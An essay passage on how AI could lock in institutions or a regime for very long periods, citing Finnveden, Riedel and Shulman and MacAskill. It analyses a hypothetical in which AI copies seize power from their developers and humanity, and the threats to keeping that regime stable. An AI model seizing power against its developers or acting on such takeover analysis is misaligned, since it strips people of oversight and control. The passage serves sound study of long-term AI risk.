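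Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds that understand the institution's goals, such as AI systems or emulations of the founders' brains. A document would not be enough, because people can dispute what it means, as they have with the American constitution for more than two centuries. Whenever a new question arose, the institution could restart an original copy of a stored mind and ask it. It could also use such copies to check new AI systems before giving them any power. The institution would also need enough force to stop outsiders from interfering, and defences against natural disasters.

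The argument depends on someone being able to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. A human group that locked in its rule this way would need to have solved that problem. If an AI seized power against its developers' wishes, that would be evidence that they hadn't solved it, and the AI would need to do so before it could safely build a successor. It might avoid building one for a while, but a rival that took the risk could overtake it.

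*Persistent Path-Dependence* (William MacAskill, 2025) challenges the common assumption that the effects of today's choices will fade over the centuries. It argues that they could last because AI might run institutions, and because people might live indefinitely, so that today's powerful people would not have to make way for a new generation. People might also design the values of the AI systems that come after them, or alter their own minds to keep their values from changing.

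MacAskill's argument could hold even if no one won a decisive advantage. Several governments might agree on the first rules for a world government or for sharing out resources in space, and those rules could then last. An early decision could also make some futures more likely for a very long time without settling which one happens. This makes his claim easier to defend than a forecast of permanent dictatorship, but it also makes lasting effects weaker evidence that one system would rule.

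### Threats that would remain

A regime of AI copies could still split. Copies that had cooperated against humanity would lose their common enemy when they won, and might disagree about who should control the chips and power stations. Stored originals could settle some disputes, but only if every armed copy accepted the answer. The regime could reduce this risk by giving most copies narrow jobs and no weapons, but the armed copies could still come into conflict.

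An AI's goals could drift even if the stored version never changed. As it learned from experience, it might gradually interpret its goals differently, and its checkers might drift in the same direction. Restarting from an original copy would undo the drift but also discard what the system had learned. A regime that restarted often enough to prevent its aims from changing could therefore struggle with new problems.

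Rivals could also stay out of reach. A missile submarine or a hidden copy of another AI might survive the takeover, and a regime that expanded into space would create new places to hide. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a reply to an order sent there would take more than eight years to arrive. A distant colony would have to govern itself in the meantime. Even if the regime sent only systems it had tested thoroughly, it couldn't correct a mistake quickly.

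Error may be the hardest threat to remove, because comparing copies can't reveal a mistake that they all share. KataGo, for example, didn't learn to defend against ring attacks from games against a copy of itself. A world regime would have no competitor to expose such a weakness, and nobody outside to repair the damage. It could set up independent teams to look for flaws, but the freedom they would need to find them might also let them rebel.

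Most of these threats would be greatest at the start, while the regime was still hunting for rivals and still relied on people to run its power stations. If it faced a 10 per cent risk of overthrow in each of its first ten years, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the decade, even if it would have been secure after that.
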